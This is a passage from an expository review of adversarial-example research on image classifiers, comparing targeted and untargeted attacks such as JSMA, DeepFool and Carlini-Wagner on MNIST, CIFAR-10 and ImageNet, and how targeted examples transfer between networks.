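The attack never undoes a choice, so a pair of pixels that looked best at the start stays white even if later steps make it unnecessary. A failed attempt therefore doesn't prove that no suitable perturbation exists, and a successful one may change more pixels than necessary.

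### 270,000 attempts

The attacked network was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional design for reading handwritten digits, and it classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. The researchers first took one picture of each digit and tried to make the network classify it as each of the other nine, with no limit on the number of pixels changed. All 90 attempts succeeded, changing between 2 pixels (0.26% of the image) and 108 pixels (13.78%).

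They then took 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets and attacked each one nine times, once per wrong label, for 270,000 attempts. Each attempt could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, which at two pixels per round allows 56 rounds, or 112 pixels. The network gave the chosen label in 97.10% of attempts, and the success rates on the three sets differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second.

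This success rate counts only the chosen label, whereas the MNIST tables of Szegedy and colleagues counted any error. The two papers also measure the size of a change differently. Papernot and colleagues limit how many pixels change (L0) but let each one go all the way to white, so the change touches few pixels but isn't faint. If all 32 pixels went from black to white, the L2 distance would be √32, or about 5.7, compared with about 1.6 for the smallest distortion Szegedy and colleagues reported on one of their MNIST networks.

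Including failed attempts raises the average change to 4.44%, which doesn't quite fit the average for successful attempts alone. Failures made up only 2.9% of attempts, so they would have had to change about 18.5% of their pixels on average to cause this rise, which is above the 14.5% cap. The discrepancy is small, but the second decimal place may be unreliable.

Darkening pixels worked less well, producing the chosen label in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, with an average change of 3.62%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels removes information the network needs to recognise anything. Another possible reason is that most of an MNIST image is black background, so an attacker who can only darken has few pixels to change.

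### Hard to leave and hard to reach

The 90,000 attempts on test images also give a success rate for each pair of source and target digits. Papernot and colleagues found clear patterns:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| As the starting digit | 1, 7, 9 | 0, 2, 8 |
| As the target digit | 0, 8, 9 | 1, 7 |

Pairs with low success rates also needed more changed pixels when they did succeed, and the target "1" was the worst on both counts.

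A likely explanation, though not one the researchers offer, is that this version of the attack can only add white. Adding strokes to a 1 can make it resemble an 8, but adding white can't remove the loops from an 8 to leave a 1. If so, the darkening attack should make 1 easier to reach, but Papernot and colleagues report only that attack's overall success rate.

They looked for their own explanation by tracking the label probabilities during the attack. For the harder pairs, the attack had to change more pixels before the original label stopped being the most probable. After that, making the target label the most probable took a similar number of further pixels for all pairs. They connect the difference between pairs to the network's confidence, which was higher for some digits than for others.

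The measurement doesn't quite show that a source/target attack takes mostly the same work as an untargeted one, plus a roughly fixed amount for reaching the chosen label. JSMA steers towards the target from the first pair of pixels, and changing the pixels that best push an 8 towards 1 may be a slow way to make it stop being an 8. This would also explain how "1" could be the target that required changing the most pixels, even though the number changed after leaving the source class was similar for every pair.

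Later tests also found some labels harder than others, but differed on which ones. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) ran a Jacobian-based attack on the same digits and found 1, 9 and 6 easiest to leave and 2, 8 and 3 easiest to reach. Turning a 9 into a 7 succeeded 94.4% of the time, though Papernot and colleagues had found 7 very hard to reach. Turning a 7 into a 9 succeeded only 20.8% of the time.

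Results on photographs are similarly mixed. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) counted how many queries an attacker needed for each pair of classes, and found deer easiest to attack and cars and trucks hardest. Pairs that look alike, such as car and truck or cat and dog, took fewer queries. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) tested single-pixel attacks on three networks, and the hardest class to reach was different for each. So the difficulty depends on both the pictures and the particular network.

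Success rates can vary widely between targets when a network has more labels. In one test in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), a targeted attack on a 100-label network succeeded 95.3% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 14.6% when it was "road". This difference is lost when success rates are averaged over all targets.

### Putting a number on hardness

A success rate depends on the cap, so Papernot and colleagues wanted a measure that combines results from several caps. For a source label $s$ and a target label $t$ they define hardness as

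$$H(s,t) = \int_\tau \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the success rate and $\varepsilon$ is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. In practice they ran the attack with nine caps, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and approximated the integral with the trapezoidal rule. For each step from one cap to the next, this rule multiplies the gain in success rate by the average of the two shares of changed pixels, and $H$ is the sum of these products.

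Three invented pairs, each with three caps, show how it behaves. For the easy pair, the sum is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.1.

| Pair | Success rate at each cap | Average % of pixels changed | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10%, 50%, 100% | 1, 2, 4 | 2.1 |
| Hard | 10%, 30%, 100% | 1, 4, 8 | 4.7 |
| Nearly impossible | 10%, 15%, 20% | 1, 4, 8 | 0.4 |

The measure ranks the first two pairs correctly but gives the nearly impossible pair the lowest hardness. The integral stops at the highest success rate the attack reaches, so it is very small for a pair on which the attack mostly fails. This probably mattered little on MNIST, where almost every attempt succeeded under a generous cap. The formula would be misleading on a network where the attack cannot reach some targets.

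Measuring hardness also requires running thousands of attacks. For a quicker prediction, Papernot and colleagues proposed the adversarial distance, the share of pixels that score zero in the first saliency map. If 196 of the 784 pixels score above zero for some target, the distance to that target is 1 − 196/784 = 0.75. A value near 1 means the attacker has few useful pixels to start with. They averaged the distance over 1,000 images, using pairs of pixels, and found a pattern similar to the hardness results.

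They then suggested defining a network's robustness as the smallest adversarial distance over all inputs and all targets. Taking the minimum over targets changes the attacker's goal, because the measure now depends on how close the easiest wrong label is. That distance matters to someone defending against an attacker who will accept any error.

The researchers also tried a simple defence, adding 18,000 adversarial examples to the training data. In 9,000 new attacks on the retrained network, the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%. The defence mainly forced this attacker to change more pixels, though the researchers call the result preliminary.

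### Whether people still see the original digit

An altered image counts as source/target misclassification only if it still shows the source. If enough white pixels turn a 1 into something everybody reads as an 8, the network is right to label it "8". To check whether people still saw the source digit, the researchers showed digits to 349 people recruited through the online service Mechanical Turk and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

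Participants recognised unaltered images as digits 97.4% of the time and named the correct digit 95.3% of the time. For altered images with at most 14.29% of the pixels changed, the figures were 95% and 90%. Above 14.29%, participants named the correct digit only 71% of the time. In a separate test of how much each pixel changed, people read the digits about as well as the originals when the change was no more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and slightly less well at the full change of 1.

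The 14.29% threshold is 112 pixels, the most the attack could change under its cap, so nearly all the successful adversarial examples fall below it. It doesn't mark a point where human reading suddenly fails. The researchers sorted the images into five groups by the share of pixels changed, and the last group ran from 14.29% to 100%. The 71% is an average over that whole range, including images that may have been almost entirely white. The head counts are also unclear. The groups of 74, 184 and 203 people add up to 461, which fits the total of 349 only if some people took part more than once.

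The study by Papernot and colleagues supports the claim that most people still see the original digit, which is what the attack needs. It doesn't show their stronger conclusion, that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation", because they never asked whether an image looked altered, and a person can notice thirty white specks and still read an 8.

### Does difficulty really rise from goal to goal?

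The chart's horizontal axis implies that source/target misclassification is the hardest goal and confidence reduction the easiest. Part of this ordering follows from the definitions, because for a given image and perturbation budget, any perturbation that produces the label $t$ also produces a wrong label. Forcing a chosen label can therefore never be easier than forcing just any wrong label. But the definitions don't show how much harder it is, and with a large budget the two could be equally hard.

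In targeted misclassification, as Papernot and colleagues word it, the attacker must "produce inputs" that get a specific label, and every successful source/target attack does that too. The two goals differ only if targeted misclassification lets the attacker start from anything. That would make it hard to compare with plain misclassification, where the attacker has to start from a given image and stay close to it. Being free to submit any pattern may make the attacker's task easier or harder than that. The static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved reached any chosen label easily on MNIST but had much less success on ImageNet.

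The experiments did not test the ranking either. All 270,000 attempts were source/target attacks. JSMA needs a target label before it can score pixels, so the researchers had no untargeted version to compare it with, and they ran no attack that aimed only to lower confidence. The closest they came to targeted misclassification was running the attack on a blank image, once for each of the ten digits. They report no measure of difficulty for these runs. They say the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly resemble the target digit, and if so, the network's labels for those four images are arguably correct.

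Later papers adopted the four goals and their ranking by difficulty. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) states as a general fact that difficulty rises from confidence reduction to targeted misclassification, and *TabAttackBench* (2025) still lists the four goals for attacks on tabular data. Others dropped the distinction between "source-target" and "targeted" attacks, which the experiments couldn't support. Carlini and colleagues, for example, use the two terms for the same attack.

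*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) directly compared the targeted JSMA with an untargeted version, which looks for the pixels that most reduce the model's score for the current label. For each image, the comparison counted only the wrong label that the targeted attack reached in the fewest steps, to be fair to that attack. The untargeted version still changed fewer pixels on average on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

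## 2015–2017: how much harder it is to force a chosen wrong label

Papernot and colleagues ranked the attacker's goals by difficulty, but every attack they ran had a chosen target, so they couldn't measure how much difficulty the choice adds. Between 2015 and 2017, other groups found that forcing a chosen wrong label can take from about 1.2 to more than 100 times the change needed to force any wrong label, depending on the images, the norm and the attack.

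### The nearest wrong label

For an image $x$ with label $y$, let $d_t(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier output the label $t$. An image can only leave the region of label $y$ by entering the region of some other label. The smallest untargeted perturbation is therefore the smallest of all the targeted ones:

$$d(x) = \min_{t \neq y} d_t(x)$$

An untargeted attacker has to cover only the shortest of these distances, while a targeted attacker has to cover the distance to the chosen label, which is longer unless that label happens to be the nearest.

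The equation also gives a way to make untargeted adversarial examples. Yuan and colleagues list two usual methods: lower the probability of the correct label, or run several targeted attacks and keep the result with the smallest perturbation. The second method needs one run for every wrong label, but it can be more accurate. In *Adversarial Ink* (2023), an attack that tried each wrong label in turn gave better results than DeepFool and PGD.

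The equation holds for the true smallest perturbations, which are infeasible to compute for a large network. The size of a successful perturbation found by an attack is only an upper bound on the true distance. A weak untargeted attack can therefore produce a larger perturbation than a strong targeted attack on the same image. Scionis and colleagues add that when the goal is any error, a targeted run that produces a wrong label other than its target still counts as a success.

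### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, searched for $d(x)$ directly. They started with a linear classifier, whose score for each label is $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. Label $k$ catches up with the current label $y$ where $f_k(x) - f_y(x) = 0$. That difference is itself a linear score with weights $w_k - w_y$, so the formula for the shortest step to a flat boundary applies, and the distance to the boundary is

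$$\frac{|f_k(x) - f_y(x)|}{\|w_k - w_y\|_2}$$

The numerator is how far label $k$ trails, and the denominator is how fast a step in the best direction closes the gap. The label $l$ with the smallest ratio is the nearest, and the smallest perturbation is

$$r = \frac{|f_l(x) - f_y(x)|}{\|w_l - w_y\|_2^2}\,(w_l - w_y)$$

Suppose a linear classifier has three labels with weight vectors (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 4), and the logits for some input are 5, 4 and 3. The second label trails the first by 1, and their weight vectors differ by a vector of length 0.5, so the input must move at least 1/0.5 = 2 for the two labels to tie. The third label trails by 2, but its weight vector differs from the first label's by a vector of length 4, so the distance is 2/4 = 0.5. The third label is therefore the nearest wrong label, even though it has the lowest logit. The step (0, 0.5) raises that logit from 3 to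 5, where it ties with the first.

In this example, an attacker who accepts any error needs a perturbation of 0.5. An attacker who must force a randomly chosen wrong label needs 1.25 on average, and one who must force the hardest label to reach needs 2. If the perturbation is limited to 1, the first attacker always succeeds, the second succeeds half the time and the third always fails.

The ratio gives the exact distance for the nearest label, but it can be too small for the others. If the third weight vector were (2, 1), a step of (2, 0) would bring the second label's score level with the first at 5, but it would also raise the third label's score to 7. An attacker who wants the second label must then also keep the third from scoring higher, and the shortest step that does both is (2, −2), which has length 2.83. If the third label's weights were (2, 0), no step could make the second label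 win. A targeted attack may therefore need a longer step to keep other wrong labels from winning, which is never a concern in an untargeted attack.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the ranking by distance also matters on real networks. AutoAttack runs its targeted attacks on the nine wrong labels with the highest logits. Melamed and colleagues instead take the 100 highest, divide each label's logit gap by the length of the difference between the gradients, and attack the nine labels that come out nearest. Two of their ImageNet photographs withstood AutoAttack but were misclassified when the attack targeted the label with the 18th-highest logit for one and the 52nd-highest for the other.

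On a network, DeepFool repeats the linear calculation:

1. Compute the score of every label and its gradient at the current image.
2. Treat these as a linear classifier and find the nearest boundary.
3. Step to that boundary.
4. If the label hasn't changed, start again from the new image.

The nearest label can change from one round to the next. The attack finally multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just past the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues usually needed fewer than three rounds. They acknowledge that the procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

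CleverHans, a widely used library of attacks, has no targeted version of DeepFool, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the attack as usable only when the attacker doesn't specify a label. DeepFool also needs a gradient for every label in every round, so the library lets the user limit how many labels it tests. FAB, a later attack that also treats boundaries as flat, likewise needs more computation as the number of labels grows. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) avoids this by aiming FAB at a fixed number of target labels, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on how many labels the dataset has.

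Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured each perturbation as a percentage of the image's L2 length. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% and took about a second each. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues reached 2.4% but took more than 50 seconds, and the fast gradient sign method needed 12%. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool needed 0.19%, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison with L-BFGS is a little uncertain, because that attack needs a target label and the researchers don't explain how they chose one.

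Overestimating the distance can also mislead. When the researchers trained MNIST networks for five more passes on DeepFool's examples, robustness rose by about 50%. Training on fast gradient sign examples sometimes lowered robustness, as did multiplying DeepFool's perturbations by 2 or 3. The researchers suspect that perturbations well above the minimum change the digit itself, for example from a 1 to a 7, so the network learns from wrong labels.

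### Sled dogs and least-likely labels

On ImageNet the nearest wrong label is often a trivial mistake. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) considered it enough to push an image away from its true label on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few labels, all very different, but wrote that on ImageNet this can lead to "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Adding a near-synonym of "husky" to the label set makes the distance from a husky image to the nearest wrong label very small, but hardly changes the distance to "airplane".

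They started from an untargeted attack, the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a small step size $\alpha$:

$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_N + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_N, y)\right)\right\}$$

The clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and within the valid range. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the attack changed each value by 1 per round and ran for ε + 4 or 1.25ε rounds, whichever was smaller, so an ε of 8 gives ten rounds. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes this as the same method as PGD under the L-infinity norm.

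The targeted version picks the label $t$ to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original image, and steps towards it:

$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_N - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_N, t)\right)\right\}$$

In a well-trained network, the least likely label usually has little in common with the true one, so the error is more striking, as when a dog is labelled "airplane". The least likely label can still be the nearest, as in the three-label example above.

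Kurakin and colleagues tested the methods on Inception v3. The table shows the model's accuracy under attack on random samples of 102 photographs. The first figure is how often the model ranked the true label first, and the second is how often it ranked the true label in its top five.

| Budget (out of 255) | One step, untargeted | Iterative, untargeted | Iterative, least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
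| 2 | 35.3% / 53.9% | 28.4% / 41.2% | 20.6% / 44.1% |
| 4 | 33.3% / 51.0% | 12.7% / 24.5% | 9.8% / 24.5% |
| 8 | 30.4% / 57.8% | 26.5% / 31.4% | 0.0% / 6.9% |
| 16 | 36.3% / 58.8% | 28.4% / 31.4% | 1.0% / 1.0% |

The one-step results support the complaint that these attacks tend to confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of sled dog. At a budget of 8, the true label came first for only 30.4% of the photographs but stayed in the top five for 57.8%, so many of the errors were near misses.

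The attack with the harder goal caused more errors. These figures measure how often the network still gave the true label, not how often it gave the least likely one, so if the attacker wanted a husky labelled as an airplane and the network called it a wolf, the attack still counts as a success. With the same budget, an ideal untargeted attack would cause at least as many errors as any targeted one, so the gap between 28.4% and 1.0% shows that the untargeted method was poor at finding the nearest wrong label. This may be because it raised the probabilities of many similar labels at once, since a step away from the true label favours whichever labels are already probable.

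*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) uses the same scoring and reports that more than 99% of the examples from the iterative least-likely method were misclassified. It also describes a one-step version of the method and suggests a random label as an alternative target.

Kurakin and colleagues then printed the altered images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. At a budget of 16, accuracy on the one-step images was 36.3% for the digital files and 36.4% for the photographs. It rose from 28.4% to 49.0% on the untargeted iterative images, and from 1.0% to 60.0% on the least-likely images. The researchers think iterative methods rely on subtle patterns that printing and photography destroy. If so, the least-likely attack worked best on the digital files but worst on the photographs because its patterns were the most delicate.

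### A margin between logits

Carlini and Wagner built a stronger targeted attack in 2016 to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities. They kept the minimum-norm problem with a chosen label $t$. In place of the condition "the label is $t$", they used a function that is zero or less exactly when the condition holds. They tried seven such functions and settled on the gap between the logit of the target and the highest of the other logits:

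$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The attack then minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$. For the cat picture from earlier, with logits of 1.95 for cat, 0.69 for dog and 0 for ship, and "ship" as the target, $f$ starts at 1.95 and falls as the ship logit approaches the cat logit. With κ = 0, $f$ reaches zero when the two are equal and stays there if the ship logit rises further. Only the size term then matters, so the optimiser shrinks the perturbation until ship is barely the top class.

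The parameter κ sets how confident the wrong answer must be. With κ = 5, the target's logit must exceed every other logit by at least 5 before the function stops falling. In a ten-label network, this guarantees a confidence of at least $1/(1+9e^{-5})$, or about 0.94. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they measured distances, because extra confidence takes a larger perturbation.

In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the constant $c$ sets how much weight goes to reaching the target label relative to keeping the change to the image small. They used a modified binary search to find the smallest $c$ that still produces the target label. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they wrote each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and optimised $w$. They also started from several random points near the image to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution.

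The choice of objective function mattered more as the target got harder. Carlini and Wagner tested three cases for each image. In the best case, they attacked every wrong label and kept the one that needed the least change. In the average case, they picked a wrong label at random, and in the worst case, they kept the label that needed the most change. On MNIST, attacks using the logit margin always succeeded in all three cases. Attacks using the same margin computed on softmax probabilities succeeded in 80% of best cases, 44% of average cases and 18% of worst cases.

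The averages for the weaker function would have suggested the opposite. Its mean distance fell from 4.55 in the best case to 2.93 in the worst, because Carlini and Wagner averaged only over successful attacks, and only the easiest images still succeeded against the hardest labels. (These numbers look like squared distances. The logit margin's best, average and worst figures in the same comparison are 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03, and their square roots are close to the final L2 distances given below.)

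Attacks using cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks had used, succeeded every time but needed larger changes to the image than attacks using the logit margin. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the gradient of cross-entropy, which was about half a million times larger at the adversarial example than at the original image. A value of $c$ large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore far too large near the end.

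Carlini and Wagner built two more attacks from their L2 attack. The L0 version runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel that contributed least, fixes that pixel at its original value and repeats until the attack fails. JSMA instead starts with an empty set of pixels to change and adds to it. The L-infinity version penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes stay below it.

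### The price of a chosen label

Carlini and Wagner's attacks found an adversarial example with the right target for every image they tried, so success rates don't distort the distances between goals. They used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. For ImageNet they report an "untargeted" column in place of the best case and a "least likely" column in place of the worst:

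| Norm | Dataset | Best case, or untargeted | Average case | Worst case, or least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L0 (pixels) | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| L0 (pixels) | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| L0 (pixels) | ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| L-infinity | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
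| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| L-infinity | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

On MNIST, forcing a random wrong label required 1.3 times the L2 change needed for the nearest one, and forcing the hardest label required 1.9 times. On ImageNet the factors were 3 and 7. Forcing the least likely ImageNet label required changing 108 times as many pixels as causing any wrong label. The gap on CIFAR-10 is somewhat inflated because the network already misclassified about 20% of the images, which need no change when any wrong label will do.

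Even the harder goals required only small changes to the image. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers. An L2 distance of 2.22 spread over that many numbers typically changes each one by about one brightness step out of 255.

Carlini and Wagner's averages don't quite support their claim that they could give an ImageNet photograph any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. One brightness step is 0.004, which was the average change for an untargeted attack, but a random target took 0.006 on average and the least likely label took 0.01, or between two and three steps.

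### Why the gap varies

The size of the gap depends heavily on the norm. The L0 gap is probably huge because the attacker changes the most influential pixels first, and each can only go as far as black or white. Reaching a distant label then takes many more pixels, each of which helps less than the last. Under L-infinity, the ImageNet gap looks small partly because 0.004 is the smallest possible change to an ordinary image file, so the measured distance to the nearest wrong label can't be lower, though the true distance may be far smaller.

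The norm can also change which label is nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the L-infinity distance to a label is the score gap divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences, instead of by their L2 length. Suppose two wrong labels both trail the correct one by 1, and their weight differences are (3, 0) and (2, 2). The first label is nearer under L2 (0.33 against 0.35), but the second is nearer under L-infinity (0.25 against 0.33).

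Adding labels tends to bring the nearest wrong label closer. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 by merging classes into one called "other". Reducing the ten output labels to six made little difference to robustness, but reducing them to four or two clearly improved it. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that robustness to the one-step attack fell steadily as the number of categories grew, even with the training set held at 10,000 images. Neither experiment measured the distance to a chosen label on the same models, so they explain why the nearest wrong label gets easier to reach with more labels, but not how the difficulty of forcing a chosen label changes.

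Forcing a chosen label is also easier when it resembles the true one, and adversarial training can strengthen this effect. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) compared targeted PGD attacks on an ordinary and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. On the adversarially trained network, the attacks changed an animal's label to another animal much more easily than to a vehicle. Adversarial training therefore hinders an attacker who needs a label from the other group more than one who accepts any error.

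The strength of the attack can matter as much as the goal. On MNIST, DeepFool needed an average L2 change of 2.11 to get any wrong label, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 1.76 to force a random one. On CIFAR-10, their attack needed 0.51 even for the hardest label to force, less than DeepFool's 0.85 for any wrong label. On ImageNet, DeepFool needed 0.91 for any wrong label and their attack needed 0.96 for a random one. Comparing these two attacks without allowing for their strength would suggest that forcing a chosen label is no harder than getting any wrong one.

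Weak attacks also exaggerate the gap between goals when the same method serves for both. JSMA changed 20 MNIST pixels in the best case, 56 in the average case and 180 in the worst, a ninefold range where Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack had a fourfold one. The fast gradient sign method shows this most clearly:

| Success of the one-step attack | Best case, or untargeted | Average case | Worst case, or least likely |
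|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |

Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked and recorded a failure only if none did, so a tight budget doesn't explain these failures. The attack moves the image along a single straight line. To cause any error, the line only has to leave the correct region, but to reach a chosen label it has to pass through one particular region out of 999. The iterative version of the attack can change direction, and on ImageNet it reached a random target label 99% of the time and the least likely label 98% of the time. Its average change for the least likely label was 0.03, three times what Carlini and Wagner's own attack needed.

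Input size seems to matter too. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but kept the content the same. Targeted attacks consistently needed more L2 distortion than untargeted ones, but the difference was small and decreased as image size increased.

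They also argue geometrically that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that isn't too small, so even one particular label's region is nearby. But this assumes that the images of each class spread out smoothly, and their own measurements show that real image classes are concentrated in small parts of the space. The experimental result is therefore better supported than the explanation.

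Their finding seems to clash with the ImageNet figures, where the largest images had the widest gap. This is partly because ImageNet has a hundred times as many labels as MNIST, and partly because of how the gap is measured. If we convert the L2 distances into a typical change per value, a random label took about 16 brightness steps on MNIST and the nearest one took 12, a difference of nearly 4. On ImageNet the figures are about 0.5 and 0.2, so the gap is wider as a ratio but much smaller as an amount, at 0.3.

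### An attack left out and then reported

Carlini and Wagner say they don't consider untargeted attacks because these are "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. This is right as a statement about capability, since an attacker who can force any chosen label can also force an error. In a footnote they describe an untargeted attack as a "more efficient (and often less accurate)" way of attacking every label and keeping the closest result, and their DeepFool results support the point about accuracy.

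For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner could follow their own advice and find the best case by running a targeted attack on each of the nine wrong labels. Running 999 attacks per ImageNet photograph would have taken far longer, so they write that they estimated the best and worst cases from 100 randomly chosen labels. But the ImageNet results are labelled "untargeted" and "least likely", and they don't explain how they computed the untargeted column. If its value of 0.32 is the best of 100 random labels, it is probably too high, because the sample would contain the nearest label only about one time in ten. If it comes from a direct untargeted attack, they used the kind of method they considered less accurate. The average of 0.96 for targeted attacks is also an upper bound, so the true ratio between the two goals could be somewhat above or below 3.

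The 2019 survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* still reported that researchers considered untargeted attacks less powerful than targeted ones and had given them less attention. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most theoretical and practical work had instead focused on untargeted attacks.

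## 2016–2026: whether a chosen wrong label carries over to another model

Carlini and Wagner's attacks needed white-box access. An attacker without it can build the adversarial example on their own network (the surrogate) and submit it to the network they want to fool (the victim). Szegedy and colleagues had shown that errors transfer this way, and Nguyen and colleagues had shown that some fooling images keep their label on another network. Neither result shows whether a network the attacker has never seen will give a slightly altered photograph the attacker's chosen label.

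### Five networks and a hundred photographs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took 100 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all classified correctly. For each photograph, they chose by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one. They then built adversarial examples on one network and tested them on the other four.

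They scored the untargeted attack by the victim's accuracy, where lower is better for the attacker, and the targeted attack by the matching rate, the share of images to which the victim gives the chosen label. The table gives the range of results on networks that were not used to create the attack. The size of the change is the root mean square per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Built on | Size of change | Untargeted: accuracy left | Targeted: matching rate |
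|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.2–1.6 | 84–100% | – |
| One network | about 23 | 5–39% | 0–4% |
| One network | about 31 | – | 0–5% |
| Four networks | about 17 | 0–6% | – |
| Four networks | about 30 | – | 11–46% |

Very small perturbations fooled the surrogate but almost no other network. Most untargeted examples transferred at about 23 brightness steps, a visible change equal to 9% of the range, while random noise of the same size left accuracy at 67–86%. Targeted examples always worked on their own surrogate but almost never on another network, and enlarging the change to 31 steps didn't help. The target label was among the other network's five most likely labels at most 10% of the time.

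### Leaving a region and reaching one

Suppose an attacker uses network A to build a perturbation that makes a cat image come out as "ship". It shifts A's logits for cat, dog and ship from (3, 2, 0) to (1, 2, 4), so A outputs "ship". On network B the same perturbation shifts the logits from (3, 2, 0) to (1, 2.5, 1.5), so B outputs "dog". As an untargeted attack, the perturbation transfers because B's output is also wrong. As a targeted attack, it fails because on B "ship" scores higher than "cat" but lower than "dog". A targeted attack needs the chosen label to beat every other label, but the attacker can't see the other labels' scores on B.

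Liu and colleagues illustrated this with a photograph of an anemone fish. They took a flat slice through the space of images, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other, and plotted the label each network gave at every point. All five networks gave the correct label only in a small central patch, and the outlines of the five patches nearly coincided. A step that leaves the patch on one network therefore usually leaves it on the others. Farther out, the networks disagreed about the labels, even among the three ResNets. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the slice, so for each network the slice contained no targeted example for at least 979 labels. The plot supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because it covers one photograph and only two of more than a hundred thousand dimensions.

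The region that VGG-16 classified correctly also contained a small hole where only VGG-16 gave a wrong label. A small perturbation that lands in such a hole fools VGG-16 but no other network, which fits the first row of the table.

The gradients of the five networks were almost at right angles to each other. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble one linear classifier. Still, when two networks mislabelled the same image built on VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label 13–40% of the time, against about 0.1% if they had chosen labels at random. In the anemone fish slice, the first wrong label that all three ResNets gave along the gradient was "orange". So a wrong label can carry over between networks when they already tend to agree on it, but this doesn't help an attacker who wants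 a different label.

### Building on several networks at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They averaged the output probabilities of four networks, pushed the average towards the target label, and tested the resulting images on a fifth network, the victim. The matching rate was 46% for ResNet-50, 43% for ResNet-101, 38% for ResNet-152, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. The ResNets may have been easier to fool because the four surrogates always included the other two ResNets. A perturbation of 31 steps had achieved nothing with a single surrogate, so the larger perturbation doesn't explain the improvement.

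They drew a second slice in the direction of one of these targeted examples, with ResNet-101 as the victim. The target label's regions on the four surrogates overlapped closely. ResNet-101's region for that label was much smaller but had nearly the same centre. Attacking four networks at once seems to move the image towards the middle of the region they share, where a fifth network is more likely to give the target label too.

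Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and labels they didn't know. Of the targeted examples built on VGG-16 alone, 57% got labels irrelevant to the photograph, but only 2% got labels close to the target. For those built on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai's labels aren't ImageNet's, so the researchers judged closeness by eye. For a picture of rose hips with the target "stupa", Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

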